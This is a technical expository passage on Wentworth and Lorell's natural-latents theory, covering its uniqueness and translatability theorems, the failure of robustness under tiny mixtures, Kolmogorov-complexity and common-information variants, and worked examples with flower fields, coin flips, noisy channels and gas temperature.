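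Wentworth and Lorell also think these results give a reason to expect natural latents in many different minds. A system that has to predict some observables from others, with limited capacity at some step, has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator. For example, if someone could send only one bit about a plant's height to a person guessing its colour, the best bit to send would be the species. A system that has to cope with losing any one input has a reason to track a variable that every input reveals, and the natural latent is the largest such variable.

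This is a plausible expectation rather than part of the theorem, and it is weaker for systems with plenty of capacity. A review posted below Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 article describes an agent that replaces the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The catalogue still contains the information, but it may not be easy to extract. The reviewer considers this acceptable for communication, but a problem for anyone trying to read the concept from the agent's internals.

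### Unique up to relabelling

If $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are both natural over the same observables, each is both a mediator and a redund, so each is a function of the other. It would be enough for each to be a smallest mediator. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* points out that any mediator determines a smallest one, so two smallest mediators must determine each other.

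Two latents that determine each other can differ only in their labels, as when one person writes the species as 0 and 1 and another writes "sunflower" and "tulip". *A Classical Analog to Entanglement Reversibility* (2015) proves the same for the largest exact redund. The proof divides the observables' values into as many blocks as possible, so that a height in one block never occurs with a colour in another. In the original field, the short heights form one block with red and pink, and the tall heights form another with yellow and orange. Neither block can be split further, because every height within a species occurs with both of that species' colours. The largest redund identifies which block a plant is in, so two versions of it can differ only in how they label the blocks.

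If a latent is a temperature with a thousand possible values, any relabelling that permutes them gives an equally good version of the latent, even if it puts neighbouring temperatures far apart. By this standard, the two psychologists who rotated their factors also had the same latent, provided that each treats the pair of factors as one latent. The theorem gives no reason to prefer verbal and spatial ability to general ability and a preference for words. It also guarantees only that a function between the labels exists, and someone still has to find it.

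In the approximate case, if every mediation and redundancy error is at most $\epsilon$, then the conditional entropies $H(\Lambda_1 \mid \Lambda_2)$ and $H(\Lambda_2 \mid \Lambda_1)$ are both at most $3\epsilon$.

The field with misleading flowers has two such latents. Alice classifies plants by height and is always right about the species. A florist classifies them by colour and is wrong about one plant in a hundred. Both classifications mediate exactly. Height determines Alice's and leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the florist's, and colour does the reverse. The bound is therefore 0 + 0 + 0.08 bits in each direction, which is also the actual uncertainty about one classification given the other, so approximate uniqueness allows disagreements of this size. Alice is right whenever they disagree, but the joint distribution of height and colour gives no reason to prefer her classification.

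The probability of a wrong guess is at most half the conditional entropy, a result that *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* credits to Hellman and Raviv. For Alice and the florist, this gives at most 4%, compared with the actual 1%. Disagreements also don't build up as more people join. If a third person has a natural latent with equally small errors, the theorem applies directly to that person and Alice, so their bound doesn't depend on the florist.

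For a constant, though, the bound excludes nothing, because the constant's mediation error (0.92 bits) and the redundancy error of Alice's classification (0.08 bits) add up to 1 bit, the entire entropy of her classification.

### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example applies the theorem to a mediator and a redund that contain very different amounts of information. Carol has a coin and considers every bias (probability of heads) from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so the median shows which side came up more often. Then she flips the coin another 1,000 times. The observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two batches of flips, the mediator $\Lambda$ is the bias, and the redund $\Lambda'$ is the median of the first batch.

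The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so the redundancy error given $X_1$ is also zero. The second batch can leave that median uncertain, because it usually has the same majority as the first batch but may not if the coin is nearly fair.

To measure this doubt, let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of heads in the two batches. With a uniform prior on the bias, each value of $N_2$ from 0 to 1,000 has probability 1/1,001. For each value, Wentworth and Lorell's script adds up the probabilities of every $N_1$ below 500 to get the chance that tails won the first batch. It then computes the entropy of that yes/no outcome and averages over $N_2$, which gives $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) = 0.058$ bits.

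They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the median is uncertain mainly for coins within 0.03 of fair. These coins make up 6% of the prior. If each has about 1 bit of uncertainty, the average over all coins is 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem with one number for both redundancy errors, namely the larger of the two. In this example, their bound on the uncertainty about the median given the bias is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave a better bound as an exercise, and the inequality with separate errors supplies it:

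$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 \text{ bits}.$$

The true value is lower still. It can be calculated approximately by treating the proportion of heads in a batch as normally distributed around the bias $p$. Near $p = 1/2$, the standard deviation is $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, with $n = 1000$. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $h(q)$ for the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability $q$. Then

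$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \approx \int_0^1 h\big(\Phi(2\sqrt{n}\,(p - \tfrac12))\big)\,dp \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} h(\Phi(z))\,dz \approx \frac{2.606}{63.2} \approx 0.041 \text{ bits}.$$

The same approximation gives 0.058 bits for the redundancy error, which matches the script's result. The two figures differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Someone who knows the bias needs to allow for chance only in the first batch, but someone who has seen only the second batch needs to allow for chance in both.

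This also explains the 0.017-bit gap between the bound and the true value, which is the information the exact bias would add about the first median for someone who had already seen the second batch. The sharper inequality, which also conditions on $\Lambda$, closes the gap completely. Once Carol knows the bias, the second batch adds no information about the first median, so $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2, \Lambda)$ is also 0.041 bits.

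A bound of 0.058 bits means that someone who knows the bias will guess the median wrong at most 2.9% of the time. The actual rate is about 1.3% by the normal approximation.

The median is nevertheless far from a natural latent. By a similar approximation, the mutual information between the batches is about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for only 0.94 bits of it. Two batches with the same majority still have much more in common, such as whether heads came up 60% or 90% of the time. The median falls far short of determining the bias, even though the bias determines the median.

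The small error also depends on the uniform prior. If Carol had known from the start that the bias was between 0.49 and 0.51, even someone who knew the bias exactly would have about 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the median. The redundancy error given the second batch would be at least that large, so the theorem would still hold but guarantee almost nothing.

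## The translatability theorem and its assumptions

Alice can study her own latent as closely as she likes, but she may never see Bob's. The translatability theorem of Wentworth and Lorell gives the condition under which this doesn't matter. Suppose both agents assign the same distribution to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between them. Then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0 \ \text{ for every mediator } \Lambda^B \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \Lambda^A \text{ is natural.}$$

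The right-to-left proof takes one step, given that a mediator determines every redund. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines Alice's.

For the other direction, suppose that Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could use. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both mediators, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone. That makes it a redund, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural.

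The same two choices of latent show how good a guarantee Alice can have when her latent is only approximately natural. If Bob may use any exact mediator, the largest uncertainty he can leave about her latent satisfies

$$\max_{j} H(\Lambda^A \mid X_j) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda^B} H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2).$$

The lower limit comes from letting Bob use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and the upper limit is the bound from the earlier theorem. They differ by at most a factor of two, so the redundancy errors are a good measure of how much uncertainty Bob's latent could leave about Alice's. If Alice classifies plants by height in the field where one flower in a hundred is misleading, her errors are 0 and 0.08 bits. The two limits then coincide, and Bob's worst choice of latent leaves exactly 0.08 bits of uncertainty about her classification.

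### Every Bob, or one in particular

Naturality is necessary only because the theorem requires translation to work "whatever mediator Bob uses". Suppose Alice uses height class, which isn't natural. If Bob also uses height class, her latent translates perfectly. If he keeps a full record of height and colour, any function of the data translates into his latent. Alice's choice fails only if Bob has discarded the height within each species, for example by using colour class. A latent that isn't natural may therefore still translate between two given agents, but Alice can't count on that without knowing more about Bob.

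Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to scientists who want their concepts to survive into future theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents over them are functions of the new theory's latents. The old theorist can check for naturality without waiting for the new theory. Wentworth and Lorell have in mind cases like Newtonian gravity, which general relativity has to reproduce in the appropriate limit. But the two theories of gravity make slightly different predictions, and the theorem is weakest at handling such small differences.

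### What each direction uses

As the earlier bound showed, sufficiency needs only Alice's redundancy and Bob's mediation. The proof of necessity doesn't establish Alice's mediation, which the theorem assumes. Without that assumption, a constant latent would also count as translatable, because a constant is a function of any variable. Strictly, then, Alice's redundancy guarantees translation, and her mediation ensures that the translated latent accounts for the whole relation between the observables.

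Translation can work in only one direction, as it does from Bob's height class to Alice's species. If both latents are natural, each latent's redundancy pairs with the other's mediation, so translation works both ways.

An exact translation, meaning a function that gives Alice's latent from Bob's with probability 1, stays exact after either of them learns more about the plants. Bob could inspect a plant hidden from Alice and report only its height class, and she would know its species. With an approximate translation, an average uncertainty of $\epsilon$ bits can rise to $\epsilon/p$ bits after an observation that had probability $p$. Translation would be useful to a person who relied on an AI system to observe things for them, but only for latents that the observables nearly determine, and people often care about things that no ordinary sensor reading settles.

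### The weaker guarantee of March 2025

We need a joint distribution over both agents' latents to say that one is a function of the other. The agents agree on the distribution of the observables, and each agent's model adds a rule for its own latent given the observables. Bob can add Alice's latent to his model by copying her rule. But if the latents contain noise, the shared distribution and the two rules don't determine how Alice's noise relates to Bob's.

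In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell dealt with this as they had in 2023, by assuming that the two latents are independent given the observables. Alice could always make this true by discarding the value of her latent and drawing a new one from $P[\Lambda^A \mid X_1,X_2]$ with fresh random bits. The draft then guaranteed that her latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that it can be produced from his latent plus independent noise. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* used the same relaxation.

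A translated latent need not match Alice's actual latent. Suppose Alice's latent is $(S, C)$, the species together with an unrelated coin toss. A translator can work out the species from Bob's height class and then toss a new coin. The result has the right joint distribution with the observables, but it matches Alice's latent only half the time. This doesn't affect predictions about the plants, since the coin has no bearing on them, but it would matter if Alice wanted to know whether she and Bob were talking about the same thing.

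The September version places a stronger condition on Alice's latent and reaches a stronger conclusion, which concerns the latent's actual value. The condition, a deterministic form of redundancy, rules out the coin and makes the assumption of independent latents unnecessary. Many plausible latents contain noise, though, and whether nearly deterministic ones can always replace them is a separate problem.

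The draft's proof of necessity is slightly different because it lets Bob use all the observables except one. With two observables, this again leaves him with either $X_1$ or $X_2$.

### A shared division, and a Bob who explains the relation

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the data in two. They can disagree about other things they observe, such as the plants' scent, without affecting the theorem. But if they divide the same data differently, two exactly natural latents can be unrelated. For example, regrouping the three coin tosses made $A$ natural instead of $S$, and neither carries any information about the other.

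Bob's latent must also mediate under Bob's own model. Alice can't test this by gathering more data about the flowers, because his latent isn't in the data. If Bob has only memorised the probabilities of the sixteen combinations of height and colour, his model has no latent, which is equivalent to having a constant one. This leaves the full 1 bit of the relation between height and colour unexplained, and Alice's species can't be a function of a constant.

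This assumption is easier to meet than the memorising Bob suggests, at least for a system that makes predictions. Suppose Bob predicts colour from height, and let $Z$ be his complete internal state at some step between reading the height and giving his probabilities for the colour. He computes those probabilities from $Z$ alone, so if they are correct, height has no more to say about colour once $Z$ is known:

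$$P[X_2 \mid X_1, Z] = P[X_2 \mid Z].$$

So $Z$ is a mediator. Even for the memorising Bob, the table row he has just looked up is a mediator while he makes a prediction. The assumption is harder to satisfy when $\Lambda^B$ is only a selected part of his internal state, because some of the relation may bypass that part.

### Predictions that are only nearly equal

The proof combines redundancy from Alice's model with mediation from Bob's, which it can do only because both models assign the same distribution to the observables. In practice, two agents will rarely agree exactly. It would be very useful if small disagreements weakened the conclusion only slightly, because a system slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would then have to contain approximate versions of people's natural latents for that part.

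No such result holds when KL divergence is the measure of disagreement, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed in June 2024. In its counterexample, $X_1$ is a random message of a million bits that someone sends through a channel, and $X_2$ is the million-bit message that comes out. Under a distribution $P_0$, the channel works perfectly, so $X_2 = X_1$. Under $Q_0$, it is broken and the output is random, whatever the input. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it doesn't:

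$$P = (1-2^{-50})\,P_0 + 2^{-50}\,Q_0, \qquad Q = 2^{-50}\,P_0 + (1-2^{-50})\,Q_0.$$

Under Alice's distribution, the two messages nearly always match, and she gives any matching pair about $2^{50}$ times the probability that Bob does. The divergence $D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ is therefore about 50 bits, and the same reasoning about pairs that don't match shows that $D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ is also about 50 bits. Both are tiny compared with the million-bit messages.

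Yet Alice's natural latent is the message itself, while Bob's is a constant, since he sees almost no relation to explain. Both are accurate to about $2^{-30}$ bits (a billionth of a bit). For an $N$-bit channel and a mixing probability of $2^{-M}$, the errors are about $N/2^M$ bits, the divergence is about $M$ bits, and the two latents differ by $N$ bits of information. The difference can thus be exponentially larger than the divergence while both latents remain almost perfectly natural.

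Alice and Bob could still have chosen a common latent. Let $\Lambda^*$ be the message if input and output match, and the word "different" if they don't. Given $\Lambda^*$, the two messages are almost exactly independent. Given either message, the only uncertainty about $\Lambda^*$ is whether the other message matches, and both agents are nearly certain about that.

| Latent | Largest error under Alice's $P$ | Largest error under Bob's $Q$ |
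|---|---|---|
| A constant | About 1,000,000 bits | About $2^{-30}$ bits |
| The input message, $X_1$ | About $2^{-30}$ bits | About 1,000,000 bits |
| $\Lambda^*$ | Less than $2^{-44}$ bits | Less than $2^{-44}$ bits |

The guarantee still fails, because even if Alice adopts $\Lambda^*$, Bob can still use a constant, which mediates almost perfectly according to his beliefs. If the channel works, his latent will contain none of the message.

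Commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* disagreed about how much its example matters. One doubted that latents should be robust to a 50-bit update, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it should then change their concepts. This commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel, and a probability for each hypothesis, instead of looking for one latent over the mixture. Another commenter drew a more pessimistic conclusion for AI alignment, that two agents can share the observables and be close in KL divergence but still not share a concept.

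It seems right that Alice's and Bob's latents should differ, since the two agents hold different beliefs about the world. But the theorem was supposed to apply without Alice having to know Bob's beliefs in such detail.

### Measuring disagreement in another way

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* acknowledges that two distributions can have a KL divergence that is small in this sense without being close, and that another measure might be better. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up KL divergence because they hope to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which needs information-theoretic bounds.

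Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two agents give to any one event, provides a simple guarantee. Let $f_1(X_1)$ be Alice's latent, let $f_2(X_2)$ be her best guess at it from the other observable, and suppose she expects the two to disagree with probability $\eta$. If Bob's distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of hers, he expects them to disagree with probability at most $\eta + \delta$. Given his mediator, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent, and two independent quantities can't agree more often than the most likely value of either one occurs. So under Bob's distribution, the best guess at Alice's latent from his is wrong with probability at most $\eta + \delta$. With one misleading flower in a hundred and beliefs that differ by at most 0.02, this bound is 3%. In the channel example $\delta$ is almost 1, so the guarantee is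 empty, as it should be.

A guarantee in bits is harder to get, even when the agents' distributions are very close. Suppose Alice keeps her distribution and Bob thinks the channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken. The KL divergences are only about 0.001 and 0.04 bits. But if Alice's latent is the input and Bob's is the output, the uncertainty about her latent under his distribution is about 1,000 bits, because a broken channel leaves a million bits unknown. A translator that copied the output would still be right 999 times in 1,000.

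*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers another possible repair, which replaces each agent's latent with one made by resampling. Each agent redraws every observable from its probability distribution given the others. In the channel example, Bob's resampled latent is nearly always noise, but it has a $2^{-50}$ chance of containing the input and the same chance of containing the output. Alice's nearly always contains the message and occasionally contains noise. The latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the observables, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, about what a given value of the latent implies.

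An addendum to the post from July 2024 extends this beyond the example. For $n$ observables, the expected divergence between the two agents' rules for the resampled latent is at most $n$ times the divergence between their predictions, since each redrawn observable can contribute at most that much. With two observables and 50 bits, this again gives 100 bits. The post calls the bound mediocre because of the factor $n$. The resampled latents also contain noise, so this repair gives up the idea that one latent is a function of the other.

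The post's last suggestion is to assume that the environment has a single true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural over it. This removes the disagreement by definition, but neither agent can observe the whole distribution to check.

### Latents that stay natural as the weights change

In the channel example, Alice and Bob consider the same two hypotheses and differ only in how likely they think each one is. That suggests looking for latents that remain natural whatever weights an agent gives the hypotheses. johnswentworth (2024) studied this case in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, though the puzzle there was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

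Let $P_1, \dots, P_k$ be distributions over the same observables, and let an agent's prediction be a mixture of them with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$, with the rule for the latent given the observables held fixed. If the latent is natural to within $\epsilon$ for every choice of weights, it is natural to within $\epsilon$ under each $P_j$, because one allowed choice gives all the weight to $P_j$. The post calls this version trivial, but it matters for translation because agents who share the $P_j$ and such a latent can disagree completely about the weights, and the latent will still be natural for all of them. $\Lambda^*$ is an example, because its errors are never more than about 1 bit out of a million at any weighting.

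*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* also gives a version with weaker assumptions. It requires the errors to be small at one set of weights and to have zero slope there, so that slight changes in the weights don't change the errors to first order. The redundancy result is sound even without the slope condition, because the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors under the separate hypotheses. The error under $P_j$ is therefore at most $\epsilon/\alpha_j$.

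For mediation, a zero slope at a single set of weights is not enough, and the flower field itself is a counterexample. Imagine two hypotheses about the field. Under one, the tosses $A$ and $B$ always come out the same, and under the other they always differ. An agent who gives each hypothesis probability 1/2 predicts exactly the original field, in which species is exactly natural. If the weights are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the mediation error of species is

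$$1 - h(\alpha) \text{ bits},$$

where $h$ is again the entropy of a yes/no question. This is zero at $\alpha = 1/2$, and so is its slope. Yet under either hypothesis alone, species leaves a full bit of the relation unexplained. Someone who wants to rely on the result should therefore check the errors over the whole range of weights. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the error is already 0.53 bits.

Even the safe version only helps an agent identify which latents will survive a change of mind between hypotheses it has already listed, because an agent that has never thought of Bob's hypothesis can't include it in the mixture.

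### Agreeing on the data instead of the predictions

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops a version of the theorem that needs no probability distributions because it uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the post's story, one such reasoner enters a foreign bar, points at another customer's unfamiliar drink, and asks for one of those. The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, serves a drink that matches what the newcomer expected. The two have agreed on a category from only one or two examples. They could have failed to agree if the newcomer had been sorting drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content.

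In this version the observables are particular strings of bits, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the latent is a string too. Each observable also has its own remainder $\phi_i$, and a fixed computer produces $x_i$ from $\Lambda$ and $\phi_i$. The two conditions become statements about length:

- **Mediation:** $\Lambda$ and all the remainders together are within $\epsilon$ bits of the shortest such description of the whole data set.
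- **Redundancy:** for each $i$, the latent $\Lambda'$ and a remainder for $x_i$ are within $\epsilon'$ bits of the shortest such description of $x_i$ alone.

If $\Lambda$ satisfies the mediation condition and $\Lambda'$ the redundancy condition, then

$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le O(\epsilon + \epsilon' + \log K(x)),$$

where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole data set, and $K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is that of $\Lambda'$ for programs that are given $\Lambda$.

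Ignoring small overheads, a list of the heights of 10,000 typical plants from the flower field takes 20,000 bits to describe, and so does a list of their colours. The two together take 30,000 bits because they share 10,000 bits of species information. If the latent is the list of species, it satisfies both mediation and redundancy, because adding 10,000 bits for each list describes both in 30,000 bits, or either one alone in 20,000. Bob's latent, the list of heights, also satisfies mediation, since another 10,000 bits are enough to specify the colours. But it fails redundancy by 10,000 bits, because describing the colours by first describing the heights takes 30,000 bits instead of 20,000. A short program can again compute the species list from Bob's latent.

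This argument doesn't use either agent's prior expectations about plants, so the tiny-mixtures example can't arise. Instead of requiring the agents to make the same predictions, it requires them to have the same data, meaning the same strings divided in the same way, and to use the same computer. A difference in computers is easily allowed for by adding to the errors the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other. A difference in data is more serious. The agents may use background knowledge to shorten their descriptions, but only knowledge that each expects the other to have.

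To handle several kinds of drink, the post has the customer and bartender both sort the drinks into groups that share no information with one another, with a natural latent for each group. Only one such grouping can exist, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information. The customer and bartender then have nearly equivalent descriptions of each kind. When the bartender makes a new drink from his description plus fresh random detail, the customer recognises it. This assumes that they already see the same separate drinks on the bar, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification".

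The change also makes the result harder to use in practice, because no general procedure can compute the length of a shortest program, and the bound contains an unspecified constant that makes it informative only for long strings. In a review published below the post, the reviewer notes that the post includes no rigorous example of a natural latent of this kind, and proposes one built from a complicated program run on long random inputs. The reviewer also questions the account of categories, because people sort things partly by the features that matter to them. Two people who had seen the same drinks but wanted different things from them might have good reason to group them differently.

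## When a natural latent exists

Alice can count on translating a natural latent, but many pairs of observables don't have one. To find out whether her pair does, she can make the joint table of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which gives the probability of every combination of values. These are the tables, in per cent, for two new fields. Each height and each colour is as common in the north field as in the south.

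| North field | Red | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 150 cm | 0 | 0 | 40 |

| South field | Red | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 cm | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 150 cm | 0 | 0 | 40 |

### Blocks in the joint table

We can link a height to a colour whenever the two can occur together. In the north field, 30 cm and 50 cm both link to red and pink, so these four values form one connected block, and 150 cm and yellow form another. The south field has the same two blocks. No plant there is both 30 cm tall and pink, but the two values are still connected because 30 cm links to red, red to 50 cm, and 50 cm to pink.

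A redund can't change its value along such a path. If $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, then $f_1$ and $f_2$ must agree on every combination that occurs, so

$$f_1(30) = f_2(\text{red}) = f_1(50) = f_2(\text{pink}).$$

Every redund is therefore a function of the block's label. The label is itself a redund, because either observable determines it, so it is the largest one. Because a natural latent is always the largest redund, the label is the only candidate, up to renaming. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent within every block. Wentworth and Lorell state the same condition as independence of the observables given the value of a deterministic constraint, an equation $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ that always holds.

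The north field passes. Half of its tulips are red at either height, so the species is a natural latent, with 0.97 bits of entropy. The south field fails, because all of its 30 cm tulips are red but only a quarter of its 50 cm ones are. Height and colour have 1.25 bits of mutual information there, of which the species leaves 0.28 unexplained. The empty cell for pink flowers at 30 cm is enough to show that the field fails, because two variables can be independent within a block only if every combination of the block's values occurs.

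For a larger table, a quick test is to compare the table's rank with its number of blocks. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the two are equal, because a block has rank one when its rows and columns are independent and a higher rank otherwise. Both fields have two blocks, but the north table has rank two and the south table has rank three, so only the north field has an exact natural latent.

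### What two variables have in common

The entropy of the block label is Gács and Körner's common information. They imagined two people who each see a long record of a different observable, can't communicate, and want to write down the same string of random bits. The two can produce at most this many bits per observation, however long the records are, even if they are allowed a tiny probability of disagreeing.

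Gács and Körner's result implies that mutual information need not correspond to any variable that both people could extract. The result also has a version for individual strings of bits, where the information in a string is measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *On common information* (Muchnik, 1998) gives a simpler proof that two strings can share information that no third string isolates, and shows that this is true of many pairs.

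Wyner gave a different definition of common information in 1975, based on mediation. Suppose two machines in separate rooms have to produce $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the right joint distribution. Each can toss its own coins, but only random bits sent to both machines can make their outputs correlate. *Sufficient Conditions for the Equality of Exact and Wyner Common Information* (Vellambi and Kliewer, 2016) describes Wyner's quantity as the minimum shared randomness needed to produce the joint distribution approximately, and compares it with a later variant that requires the distribution to be exact. The shared bits act as a mediator, so Wyner's quantity is the smallest value of $I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda)$ over all mediators $\Lambda$.

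A mediator with $k$ possible values splits the joint table into a sum of $k$ tables, and within each table the row is independent of the column. The smallest such $k$ is the joint table's nonnegative rank. Braun, Jain and colleagues note in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (2016) that mathematicians have revived Wyner's quantity as a lower bound on the logarithm of this rank. Two values are enough for a mediator in the north field, but a mediator in the south field needs three.

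Mutual information lies between the two quantities, and both gaps have a meaning in terms of errors. The gap between Gács and Körner's quantity and the mutual information is the mediation error of the largest redund. For the other gap, the chain rule shows that any exact mediator satisfies

$$I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) = I(X_1;X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1).$$

The last two terms are the redundancy errors in the noise-tolerant version of the condition. Wyner's quantity therefore exceeds the mutual information by the smallest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have. If either gap is zero, both are, and the block label is a natural latent.

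Both gaps are nonzero for two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho = 0.5$, such as the standardised heights of fathers and sons in an idealised population. Any two heights can occur together, so there is only one block.

| Quantity | Formula for Gaussians | Value at $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gács and Körner's common information | 0 whenever $\lvert\rho\rvert < 1$ | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ | 0.21 bits |
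| Wyner's common information | $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$ | 0.79 bits |

The least informative mediator is a hidden Gaussian factor that has a correlation of about 0.71 with each height. It contains nearly four times as much information about the pair as the heights share, because neither height reveals the factor precisely. No exact natural latent exists, and a stronger correlation short of 1 doesn't produce one. At $\rho = 0.99$, a variable that either height determines exactly still contains 0 bits, while the heights share 2.83 bits and the least informative mediator contains 3.82 bits about them. The difference between the mediator's information and the shared information is $\log_2(1+\rho)$, so it approaches 1 bit as the heights become identical.

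### Noise and two trivial latents

The slightest noise can destroy exact blocks, as it did when one flower in a hundred was misleading. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit and $X_2$ a copy of it that is flipped with probability $q$. Even when $q$ is one in a billion, the table is a single block and only a constant is a redund, although the mutual information, $1-h(q)$, is almost 1 bit. A theory that required exact natural latents would not apply to this pair, or to almost any real data.

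Two simple latents are available instead. For a copy of $X_1$, the only error is a redundancy error of $h(q)$ given $X_2$. For a constant, the only error is a mediation error of $1-h(q)$.

| Flip probability $q$ | Error of copying $X_1$ | Error of a constant | Wyner's common information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.61 bits |

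At $q = 0.01$, the copied bit is a good approximate natural latent. This case is like the misleading-flower field, but without the variation within each species. At $q = 0.25$, the bits are so weakly related that ignoring the relation gives a smaller error than trying to describe it. At $q = 0.11$, the relation is too strong to ignore, but noise prevents either observable from determining it accurately.

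No function of the two bits has a lower total error than the better of these two latents. The four combinations of the bits can be arranged in a two-by-two table, with the latent's value in each cell. If the values in a row differ, $X_1$ alone doesn't determine the latent when that row occurs, which adds $h(q)/2$ to the total error. The same is true of columns and $X_2$. The four cells form a ring in which neighbors share a row or column, and a value that changes anywhere around a ring must change at least twice. Every latent that isn't constant therefore has a total error of at least $h(q)$.

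If Alice cares more about the largest single error than about the total, she can do better than copying. At $q = 0.11$, she can use a latent that records only whether both bits are 1. Its redundancy error is 0.25 bits given either observable, and its mediation error is about 0.01 bits. The total is slightly higher than for copying, but the largest error is half as big.

Copying and constancy don't depend on the observables being single bits. As Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out, every pair of observables has a latent whose largest error is at most

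$$\min\{\,I(X_1;X_2),\; H(X_1 \mid X_2),\; H(X_2 \mid X_1)\,\}.$$

The first option is the constant, and the others copy one observable. In many of the cases searched numerically, all with very few possible values, the best deterministic latent had an error close to this limit. An approximate natural latent is interesting only if its error is well below the limit, since anyone can reach the limit without learning anything about how the observables are related.

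A comment under Alfred and Jeremy's post gives the example of two strings of $2k$ random bits whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, with zero error, while a constant or a copy of either string has an error of $k$ bits. The original flower field is the case $k = 1$.

Noisy observables can also have a good natural latent if each repeats the same information many times. Suppose a hidden fair bit $S$ produces readings that are each independently wrong with probability 0.11. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single readings, $S$ mediates exactly but has a redundancy error of 0.50 bits. If each observable consists of five readings, the redundancy error falls to 0.055 bits, and it keeps shrinking roughly exponentially as readings are added. Wentworth and Lorell's physical examples depend on this kind of repetition.

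### Gas temperature

Wentworth and Lorell give physical examples where one would intuitively expect a natural latent, but they don't calculate errors for them. In the first, an ideal gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, and the observables are the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the same very precise estimate of the temperature. They expect the two chunks to be approximately independent given the temperature, if the chunks are far enough apart.

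A rough calculation suggests that temperature is approximately a natural latent for two chunks of gas in thermal equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of a monatomic gas at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and their kinetic energy fixes the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. If an observer's prior is spread evenly over a range of ten degrees, two such chunks have about 20 bits of mutual information. If the latent is the temperature rounded to the nearest hundred-thousandth of a degree, its mediation and redundancy errors are each below 1 bit. A constant latent would have a mediation error of the full 20 bits, and a copy of one chunk's detailed state would have an astronomically large redundancy error.

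The errors are small compared with the information the chunks share, but not in absolute terms. Finer rounding makes the rounded temperature harder to recover from one chunk, while coarser rounding omits more of the digits the chunks have in common.

This example depends on its assumptions. Without equilibrium, different parts of the gas could have different temperatures, and neither chunk would reveal the other's. Without a fixed container, an observer might not know the density of the gas and could learn it from either chunk, so temperature alone would no longer mediate between them. Each chunk must also contain enough atoms to give a good estimate of the temperature, and the observer must start out unsure of it. If a thermostat holds the gas at a known temperature, the chunks share almost no information, and a constant can serve as the natural latent.

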